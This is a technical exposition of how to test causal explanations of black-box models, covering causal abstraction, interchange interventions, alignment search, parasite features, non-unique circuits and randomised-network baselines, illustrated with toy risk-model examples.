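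The running example shows the effect of the second term. With inaccurate damage grades, the surrogate 0.4S + 0.5M accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in the score. If training also includes files in which only the smoking entry or only the damage was changed, the surrogate must also fit the score's response to these edits, which is zero for smoking and one for one for damage. This gives the correct weights, 0 on smoking and 1 on the grade. But these weights account for only 64 per cent of the variance on ordinary files, because the grading error now enters the prediction in full. A builder who chose the surrogate with the higher fidelity would therefore choose the one with the wrong weights.

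The edits greatly improved Wu and colleagues' results on CEBaB. For BERT, their proxy had an L2 error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Adding the edited reviews to S-Learner's training data reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from training on the counterfactual task, not from having more data. That may well be the main reason, but their proxy is also a full language model that reads the whole review, while S-Learner is a logistic regression on four concepts.

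The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. The proxy's error was 0.63 with 74,574 pairs made by matching reviews on their labels, and 0.45 with 19,684 pairs written by people. Matched reviews differ in many ways that the four labels don't record, and a proxy trained on them learns to treat those differences as effects of the edit. Like the rest of CEBaB's results, these come from small, old models, and the same margins may not hold for current ones.

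The proxy reads the whole input, so it avoids grading errors and the conflict they create between fidelity and correct effects. However, it is a network about as large as the original rather than a graph, and it predicts the effects of edits without showing how the concepts are related. A builder could apply the same loss to a surrogate with a readable graph, which would give better grounds for the graph's arrows into Ŷ.

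Edited inputs can't settle the arrows between concepts, however many the builder collects, because the risk model only ever receives finished files.

Changing concepts in the input also cannot reveal the black box's internal structure. In one version of their method, Wu and colleagues use interchange intervention training to force the information about each concept into a chosen part of the proxy's hidden layers. But the proxy starts as a copy of the black box and changes during training, so the black box may store the concept somewhere else or not represent it separately at all. Edited files also cannot expose terms that cancel inside the black box, like the two smoking terms in the earlier example. Finding those requires changing the intermediate values themselves.

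## Testing the graph by intervening inside the network

The risk model that computes h₁ = D + S and h₂ = S and returns h₁ − h₂ has smoking terms that cancel. Editing a patient's file cannot reveal these terms, but an auditor can expose them by holding h₂ at zero. To test a graph this way, the auditor has to decide which part of the network corresponds to each node and what change to that part counts as setting the node. The theory of causal abstraction makes these decisions precise.

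### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

Causal abstraction compares two causal models of the same system. The detailed model L has a variable for every unit in the network, and the simple model H has one for every node in the graph. For the cancelling network, H could have a single internal variable V, standing for lung damage, with the equations V = D and Ŷ = V.

A map τ turns each state of L into a state of H. Here, τ leaves the inputs and output unchanged and computes V = h₁ − h₂.

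Another map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Setting h₁ to 3 and h₂ to 1 corresponds to do(V=2), and so does setting them to 5 and 3. Setting only h₁ to 3 doesn't correspond to any single value of V, because V would then equal 3 − S and differ between patients. The analyst therefore has to list the network interventions that the comparison covers, and would leave this one out.

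Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i on the list,

τ(L under i) has the same distribution as H under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. The map ω must also cover every allowed intervention on H and preserve order, so that adding settings to an intervention on L never removes a setting from the corresponding intervention on H.

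Two models can have the same distribution of outputs under every intervention and still differ on single cases. The two loan models, Ŷ = U and Ŷ = C XOR U, have the same distribution of outputs under every setting of the sex entry, so each is an exact transformation of the other. Yet changing the sex entry reverses every decision in the second model and none in the first.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed stricter definitions in 2019. They add a map τ_U from the noise settings of L to those of H and require the two models to agree case by case. For every noise setting u and every allowed intervention i,

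τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where L(u, i) is the state of L under that noise and that intervention. In the XOR model, the same odd-numbered file is approved for a man and refused for a woman. In the model Ŷ = U, every noise value gives a man and a woman the same decision, so no choice of τ_U can work.

In a deterministic network, the inputs serve as the noise settings. The graph usually takes the same inputs, so τ_U leaves them unchanged. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues omit probability from their version of the theory. If a coarse node loses detail that matters downstream, the graph has to represent that detail as noise, as in Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstractions.

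These conditions still allow τ to compute V from every unit in the network, in which case we would learn little about where the network stores V. Beckers and Halpern therefore define constructive abstraction. The analyst sorts the units into separate groups, one for each variable in H and one for the remaining units, and τ computes each variable from its own group alone. According to Geiger and colleagues, every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the example, we merge h₁ and h₂ into a pair and then merge all pairs that have the same difference.

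### An interchange that passes and one that fails

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, so researchers usually test with interchange interventions. They run the network on a "base" input but set some of its internal units to the values they take on a "source" input. They then make the matching swap in the graph and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose a model flags a patient as high risk if the scan shows damage (D) and the patient has smoked (S) or worked with dust (A). All three inputs are 0 or 1. The proposed graph has an internal node V = S OR A, meaning "exposed to something harmful", and its output is Ŷ = V AND D. Two small networks give the right answer on all eight possible inputs:

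- The exposure network computes h₁ = S OR A and h₂ = D, then Ŷ = h₁ AND h₂.
- The pairwise network computes h₁ = S AND D and h₂ = A AND D, then Ŷ = h₁ OR h₂.

For example, the base could be a patient with damage but no exposure (S = 0, A = 0, D = 1), and the source could be a smoker with clear lungs (S = 1, A = 0, D = 0). Neither patient is high risk. In the graph, copying the source's V = 1 into the base gives 1 AND 1 = 1, so the output should change to "high risk".

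In the exposure network, h₁ is 1 on the source. Copying it into the base gives 1 AND 1 = 1, so the test passes. It also passes for the other 63 combinations of base and source, since h₁ always equals V.

In the pairwise network, h₁ is 0 on the source because this patient has no damage. Copying it leaves the output at 0, so the test fails. Choosing other units wouldn't help, because the smoker with clear lungs and a non-smoker with clear lungs and no dust exposure both put the hidden layer in the state (0, 0), so the layer doesn't preserve the value of V.

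Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the graph agree. If we match V to h₁ in the pairwise network, the network and the graph agree on 44 of the 64 combinations, or 69 per cent. A swap that never changed the network's output would score higher, at 52 out of 64, or 81 per cent, because the graph's output stays the same in most combinations. Accuracy figures should therefore be reported with this no-effect baseline.

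In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested rival algorithms with this structure on a small trained network, choosing the pairs so that half the swaps should change the output. When they searched for the variables with linear maps, the algorithm that combines the alternatives first, as the exposure network does, fitted the later layers better than the pairwise algorithm, whose accuracy fell towards 50 per cent there. The two algorithms compute the same function, so no test on ordinary inputs could have distinguished them.

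### Searching for the right direction

In the example, we assumed that a single unit would represent V. In real networks, a concept is often spread over many units, and each unit also helps represent other concepts. Constructive abstraction can't handle this directly because its groups of units must not overlap. The usual solution is to first apply an alignment map, which re-expresses the hidden layer in new coordinates without losing information, and then swap the values of those coordinates.

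Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and others developed, learns this map from data:

1. Choose a layer, a node in the graph, and the number of coordinates k that the node will get.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the layer's state on each.
3. Rotate both states, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the rest of the network from this state and compare its output with the graph's output after the matching swap.
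5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, and repeat over many pairs. The network's own weights never change.

In the cancelling risk model, the rotated coordinate (h₁ − h₂)/√2 encodes the damage, which neither unit encodes alone. The base patient has S = 0 and D = 0, which gives the state (0, 0). The source patient has S = 1 and D = 1.1, which gives (2.1, 1). Copying the rotated coordinate from the source to the base produces the state (0.55, −0.55) and a score of 1.1, which equals the source's damage, as the graph V → Ŷ requires. Copying h₁ alone would give a score of 2.1.

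The other rotated coordinate, (h₁ + h₂)/√2, has no effect on the score. Smoking therefore affects the score along two cancelling paths if we treat the units as the network's parts, and along no path if we treat the rotated coordinates that way. Both descriptions are correct for the same weights, so whether this network "uses smoking internally" depends on which parts the auditor chooses.

Interchange intervention training uses the same comparison but adjusts the network's weights instead of the map. Training the pairwise network this way would push h₁ towards carrying V. The graph would then describe the retrained network but, as with Wu and colleagues' proxy, would not be evidence about the original network.

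CAuSE (December 2025) applies the idea to distillation by training a surrogate explainer with an interchange loss. Ordinary distillation compares outputs only on intact inputs. An interchange loss can also penalise the surrogate when a swap changes its output differently from the black box's. With the inaccurate damage grades, the surrogate 0.4S + 0.5M would fail this comparison. Copying only the damage from one patient to another changes the black box's score by the full difference in damage, while copying the grade changes the surrogate's output by half the difference in grades. However, someone must find the damage inside the black box before making this comparison.

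### The case for opening the network

This approach is attractive because an auditor can record every activation in a network exactly, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where instruments miss most of the relevant variables and experiments are crude or impossible. If all the information the network uses later passes through one layer, that layer's state fully determines the output. No unrecorded variable can then influence the output from outside, so hidden confounding isn't the obstacle it is with patient records.

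For the black box Ŷ = D + 0.5R, intervening inside the network removes the bias that correlated contrast caused in the regression. Suppose a hidden layer stores D and R in separate coordinates. Copying only the damage coordinate from a patient with one more unit of damage raises the score by exactly 1.0, even if every scan comes from the same hospital. The auditor doesn't need an image editor or a second hospital that assigns scanners at random.

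One failed swap was enough to refute the match between V and h₁ in the pairwise network, and the result had no sampling error.

These advantages apply only to claims about the network, not to claims about lungs. Many auditors also can't see inside the commercial models they examine. For those who can, most of the difficulty is in finding the right coordinates, because a flexible enough search can succeed even when no such coordinates exist.

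### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of abstraction allows any invertible function as an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with this freedom, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
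2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, including values that result from earlier swaps. These are the interventions researchers use in practice.

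We can think of the alignment map in the proof as a lookup table. Each state belongs to only one input, so the map can give each input its own code, and a single real number can hold the whole code. Every new coordinate can therefore identify the entire input. After a swap, some coordinates contain the source's code and others contain the base's. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so we can define the map to translate it back into any unused state of the layer, and we choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The agreement between the network and the algorithm after a swap therefore comes from the map, although the analyst attributes it to the network.

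This result doesn't apply to the pairwise network because some of its inputs share a state. If we added a spare unit and let the hidden layer carry traces of all three inputs, too weak to affect any answer, a sufficiently complicated map could pass all 64 tests. Real networks probably do keep such traces. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, almost surely give every input a distinct state when their weights are drawn at random, ignoring rounding. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network shared a state.

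A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training can find it, so they ran experiments. One task takes four short vectors and asks whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A three-layer network learnt this with over 99 per cent accuracy. When the map was a rotation, the algorithm that works out both equalities first fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two answers. When the map was a flexible invertible network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the answers were kept. The most flexible maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

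The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector into an internal variable and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the map's limited capacity. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, the map couldn't exceed 55 per cent accuracy even on its training data, but when trained on only 1,000 swaps, it could fit over 99 per cent of them. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists, but it amounts to memorising the data.

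The other main task uses sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and a language model must supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is named first or second. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learnt the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at all four sizes. None of these random models could do the task, so the results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it.

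Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues provides the best reply. In their main tests, the training and test sentences differed but shared the same names. When they used separate names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. A map that has found a genuine variable should work on names that weren't in its training data, whereas a lookup table should fail on them. Testing on new names is therefore much more convincing than testing on new sentences, although this comparison covers only a single model and task.

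Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved during training, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This fits the common hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. But some networks evidently store some information in curved forms, such as the days of the week around a circle, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network does represent. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map was learning part of the task.

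### Reading from one direction and writing to another

Linear maps have their own version of the problem, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate. When a linear map swaps one coordinate, the new state of the layer is

h_new = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) w.

The swap reads a value along the vector r and moves the state along the vector w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general invertible linear map only requires r·w = 1, so the swap can change the state along a different direction from the one it reads.

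In the smoking example, suppose a hidden layer has one unit for D and one for S, the score is Ŷ = D, and the smoking unit has no outgoing connections. An analyst uses an invertible linear map to re-express the layer in the coordinates S and D − 0.8S. Copying in S from another input while holding D − 0.8S fixed now raises D by 0.8 for each unit increase in S, and the score rises with it. The network therefore passes every interchange test for a graph with an internal arrow of strength 0.8 from smoking to the score, even though the smoking unit has no effect on the score.

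The same network passes every test for an arrow of any strength, not just 0.8, if we choose the coordinates to match. For strength 5, they are S and D − 5S. So we can't infer the arrow's strength from perfect interchange accuracy here, or even whether it is zero. If we allow linear maps like these, the tests also can't distinguish the clean network from the cancelling one, because their hidden layers differ only by a linear change of coordinates.

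Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs a discriminating direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output when someone moves the network's state along it. The network itself doesn't have to connect the two directions.

Their deliberately absurd example is the claim that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Imagine an English language model with one extra unit that holds −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones and feeds into nothing. Another direction in the same layer determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". All the subjects are singular, so suppose its value is always −0.5. The analyst rotates the layer's coordinates so that one axis lies halfway between these two directions. Copying the value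 along this axis from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 along both directions. The verb value becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are", although gender never influences the verb when the model runs normally.

Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. Every input with the property must lie beyond a threshold δ_disc along the discriminating direction, and every input without it must lie below −δ_disc. Pushing the state beyond δ_steer along the steering direction must reliably give one output, and pushing it below −δ_steer must give the other. The two directions must not be parallel, and

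gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

The gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class, measured along the discriminating direction. Max is the farthest any ordinary state lies along the steering direction.

In the gender example, suppose the gender values lie between 0.95 and 1.05 on either side of zero, with δ_disc = 0.9 and δ_steer = 0.1. The left side is 0.4/0.1 = 4 and the right side is 0.6/1.8 = 0.33, so the condition holds easily. If the directions are perpendicular, the map can multiply a difference in gender by any factor between 0.33 and 4. A smaller factor might fail to change the verb when the genders differ, and a larger one might change it when they are the same.

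The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. Copying a value from a sentence into itself changes nothing, so the sentence about a woman keeps its singular verb, but the gender algorithm requires a plural. The gender case therefore shows that swaps between different inputs can look convincing even when the algorithm isn't a complete abstraction of the network in the formal sense.

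A second theorem extends the result to rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a small difference, so the inputs must already lie farther apart along the discriminating direction.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real language models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, applies an unrestricted linear change to only two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. They trained the gender-to-verb map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others.

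The map gave strong control over the verb in Pythia-1B, more than a pure rotation did. In the best layer of another model, Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two were about equal, each multiplying the odds by roughly 12. Restricting the map to rotations therefore does not reliably prevent this nonsensical connection, because a rotation can apparently find it too.

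An error of this kind does little harm, because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number. The addition experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is sensible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the ones digits and carries a 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, might contain a carry variable too. If it does, copying the "no carry" value from the model's run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

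Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could, and the swaps worked well in layer 20. An analyst might reasonably have announced that the carry had been found. Three further checks suggest otherwise:

- The researchers trained maps in the same layer to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead of 10. Each succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps, although no method of addition carries a 3.
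- They moved states around the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, by contrast, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.
- They removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent, give or take 0.13.

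About 45 per cent of sums of two random two-digit numbers need a carry, so a network that lost its only record of the carry should get far more sums wrong. The removal test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The drop of 0.3 points is also somewhat larger than the variation between random subspaces, so the network may use this one slightly. The ability to "carry" a 3 is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that the search would have succeeded with a false hypothesis.

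These results don't rule out a carry variable somewhere in the network. It could have a nonlinear form that these maps can't represent.

In this setting, the swap reliably changes the output even when the causal path is spurious. The false part of the path is the link from the property to the steering direction, which the alignment map supplies during the swap. In the smoking network, the file affects the smoking unit and the damage unit affects the score, but only the analyst's choice of coordinates connects the smoking unit to the damage unit.

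An auditor can apply the same checks to a distilled graph. An auditor who reports an internal arrow of strength 0.8 from smoking to the score should also try to fit an arrow of strength 5, and an arrow to the score from an irrelevant entry such as the file's reference number. If those searches also succeed, the original result provides little evidence about the network.

### Is using an ignored direction always a mistake?

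Parasite features revived an earlier dispute over "interpretability illusions", which Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda (2024) described and which also combine two directions. The first direction separates the inputs but lies in the network's null space, so changes along it don't affect the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. Swapping the coordinate halfway between them from one input to another turns a difference along the first direction into a change along the second, which alters the output. Makelov and colleagues consider this result unfaithful to the network because it depends on the null space.

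Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger (an author of both papers) and others replied in the same year that depending on the null space is not in itself a flaw, since a network may store a variable along a direction that later layers use only in part. They also suggested that some of the illusions come from the way researchers evaluate them, and that whether a result counts as an illusion depends on which definition of causality one adopts.

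A layer with two units, h₁ and h₂, illustrates both positions. Suppose the score equals h₁, so h₂ lies in the null space, and the analyst swaps the coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/√2.

If both units hold the damage D, the swap replaces the base patient's state (D, D) with the source patient's, and the score becomes the source patient's damage. The result accurately describes how damage reaches the score, even though half of the direction lies in the null space. Wu and colleagues defend this kind of case.

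If instead h₁ is always 0 and only h₂ holds D, the network never uses damage. The same swap still moves h₁ from 0 to half the difference in damage, which changes the score. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of effect an illusion.

An auditor can distinguish the faithful case from the illusion by comparing the network's states after the swap with those from ordinary inputs. In the faithful case, the swap leaves the network in a state that a real patient would produce, while in the illusion, h₁ takes a value that no patient produces. The direction's overlap with the null space can't distinguish the two cases because the direction is identical in both.

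Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. They call a feature unfaithful if it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the network, whether or not one of them lies in the null space. They offer two conditions that they expect to be sufficient for directions to be "causally unrelated", but no formal definition. Either the properties the directions represent are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along one direction doesn't change the effect of the other. In addition problems, the carry and the tens digit are related, so the case against the carry variable must depend on the experiments.

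Comparing states also works less well for parasite features than for the earlier illusions. The direction that controls verb number takes both positive and negative values in ordinary English, so a swap that makes the network use a plural verb after "the man" may leave it in a state much like its usual state after "the men".

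## Counting the graphs that remain and reporting them

In the smoking example, two graphs remain after every test the auditor can run on the risk model, because the auditor can't tell from the patient records whether smoking causes lung damage or lung damage causes smoking. The builder can pick one graph, or report both and explain what they have in common.

Longer lists of concepts can leave many more graphs. Suppose PC connects all six of Moreira and colleagues' fraud concepts to one another and can't orient any of the lines. Every ordering of the concepts then gives a graph that fits, so 6! = 720 graphs remain. But if there are no hidden common causes, a concept's direct effect on the score, with the other five held fixed, is the same in all 720. Its total effect depends only on which of the other five come before it in the ordering, so it can take at most 2⁵ = 32 values. In a linear model,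 the builder can find these values by regressing the score on the concept together with each possible set of earlier concepts in turn.

In the smoking example, this gives smoking a total effect of 0.8 if nothing comes before it and 0 if damage comes before it. The effect of damage is 1 either way.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Far more explanations can remain when the graph describes a network's internal structure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. They compared two strategies from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms networks run.

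One strategy is to find a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search uses this second strategy.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. Of all its possible circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. The researchers labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labellings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. With the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to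 place them in it.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

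Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that learns more gates has less spare capacity. But a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. In another of the XOR networks, two of the matching formulas used the same two neurons and differed only in, for instance, whether one neuron stood for "A or B" or for "neither A nor B". A working circuit may also keep working after a neuron that makes no difference is added, and the enumeration counts the result as a new circuit. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations, though the two strategies also found different algorithms and different locations.

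*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found evidence of the problem beyond toy networks, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the structurally different circuits there implemented the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

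### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it, and several explanations can do that equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

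They doubt that readers who want a single explanation can get one by choosing the simplest. It seems arbitrary to reject a different algorithm because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria instead, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out, or checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence.

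The pragmatic view is enough when all the remaining explanations give the same answer to the question. In the smoking example, it is enough for an auditor who only edits files, but not for a health department that wants to predict scores after an anti-smoking campaign.

### Scoring explanations on chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this dependence on the question explicit. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of tests, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

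The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions about a system. Its error is

L(e) = E[Dist(a(q), aₑ(q))],

where q is a question drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, a(q) is the system's true answer, aₑ(q) is the answer from explanation e, and Dist measures how far apart the answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. It equals 1 − L(e) when the questions are interchange interventions, all equally likely, and each answer counts as either right or wrong.

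In the smoking example, both graphs have an error of zero if the questions cover only patterns in the patient records and edits to files. If 10 per cent of the questions instead ask how much the average score would rise if people smoked one unit more, the reversed graph's error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and only the true graph still has an error of zero.

If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. A builder therefore can't make a graph unique by removing questions. When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. With limited data, this means reporting a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data don't rule out. The report should also include the lowest error, since all the allowed explanations might be poor.

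The researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper allows this but requires the researcher to state the choice. For example, a lender who never asks about applicants' sex would have to disclose that.

Using an average error also avoids a problem with exact causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, under the exact definition, one model either is or isn't an abstraction of another, which makes partial explanations hard to compare. With an average error, the builder has to decide how much worse than the best graph another can be and still stay in the set. DiConStruct's four graphs differed in fidelity by about as much as graphs from repeated searches would, so all four should have stayed.

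### Comparing the result with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on systems that can't contain the mechanism in question. A researcher randomises the network's weights B times, explains each random copy, and counts the number k of copies whose explanations score at least as well as the original's. The p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

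With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test doesn't need many copies.

The paper's sentiment probes on BERT failed this test, but two other experiments had more positive results. In one, probes predicted each word's part of speech from BERT's activations, and only the middle layers did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is present in the vectors for individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

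The other experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and still explained about 38 per cent after passing through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, which is evidence that training added geographical information. With random guessing as the baseline, the later layers would have appeared to add all of the geographical information, including what was already in the word vectors.

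As a test, someone distilling a black box could fit the same surrogate to randomised copies of f. Fidelity would be a poor measure here, because an untrained classifier may give almost the same score to every input, and a surrogate could easily imitate that. The share of variance explained would work better. The test can't check the arrows between concepts, because they don't depend on f.

An auditor who has only the outputs could shuffle the scores among patients, but this is a weak test. A surrogate that uses only smoking history would easily beat its shuffled versions, even though the risk model doesn't use smoking.

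### Differences that do not create a rival

Two networks may store the same concept in different coordinates. For example, one network may have separate coordinates for damage in the left lung and damage in the right, while another stores the sum and the difference of the two. Treating these as rival explanations would inflate the count.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which differences are harmless. They start from a constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. Any reversible change within a block preserves the abstraction, and so does reordering the coordinates, provided the analyst tracks which ones belong to which concept. No other change preserves every abstraction built on the blocks, though a particular abstraction may survive it.

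For example, take two concepts with one yes-or-no coordinate each, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. "Set x₁ to 0" then becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which doesn't set either coordinate to a fixed value. The same thing happens when an analyst describes a layer by S and D − 0.8S instead of S and D. Setting smoking leaves damage unchanged, so it must change D − 0.8S by an amount that depends on the patient. This second description is the one that made an ignored smoking unit appear to affect the score.

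Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea with autoencoders trained on synthetic data. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then edited whole blocks in the reference network and transferred the edits to the other four. The transferred edits had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. This is an easy test because the networks' architecture matches the process that generated the data.

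To use this theorem, a builder must already know which block stands for damage and must edit the whole block at once. The theorem also covers only deterministic models, so it doesn't apply to a graph that represents lost detail as noise.

### Recovering a coarser graph

Data that can't determine every arrow may still determine a graph that merges some of the variables. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, study a setting with unlabelled variables. The researcher sees pairs of inputs, from before and after a random intervention that may target several variables at once, but doesn't know which variables it targeted.

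Their main theorem determines which variables stay merged. Two variables share a node if every possible intervention that affects one of them, directly or through its causes, also affects the other. Their example has five variables, and each intervention targets variable 3, variables 3 and 4, or variables 4 and 5. Variables 1 and 2 never change. Variables 3 and 4 change every time, because 5 affects 3 and 3 affects 4. Variable 5 changes only when it is a target. The recovered graph therefore has three nodes, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, with the correct arrows between them.

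Suppose smoking causes damage. If every intervention targets damage, smoking stays the same, and the theorem recovers both variables and the arrow between them. Oddly, if every intervention targets smoking, the theorem loses the arrow, because both variables change every time and so stay merged. (A second theorem can recover smoking as a variable in this case, but not the arrow.) This problem arises only because the variables have no labels. With recorded values for both, a researcher can intervene on smoking and check whether damage changes.

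The theorem requires independent noise terms, faithfulness, and interventions that completely cut their targets off from their usual causes. The input must also be a smooth, reversible function of the hidden variables, so a scan that loses any detail about them doesn't qualify. Within each pair, everything the intervention doesn't affect must stay the same, which would rarely be true of two scans of a patient taken years apart.

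Li and colleagues don't claim a practical method for learning the graph, and demonstrate one possible approach only on a toy problem. For someone with annotated concepts, the theorem is mostly a warning that arrows within a merged group may be undetermined. It is more relevant to methods that extract unlabelled features from a network and then draw arrows between them.

### Certifying agreement without choosing a graph

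A builder may not need to find the right graph if all the remaining ones agree about the interventions that matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure:

1. List every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Decide which interventions are allowed, give each one a cost, and set a maximum cost.
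3. Find the cheapest intervention about which two remaining candidates disagree.
4. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the remaining candidates agree about every allowed intervention within the maximum cost.

If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate predicts all those interventions correctly. The researcher can tell when to stop without knowing which candidate is true.

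Observations alone can't provide this guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method that uses only observations has a worst-case expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between the candidates. The two candidate graphs give 0 and 0.8 for the effect of smoking, so any single number reported from the patient records is off by at least 0.4 under one of them, no matter how many patients there are.

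The researchers tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the label is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour to predict the label. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based label 26 per cent of the time. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this fell to 3 per cent.

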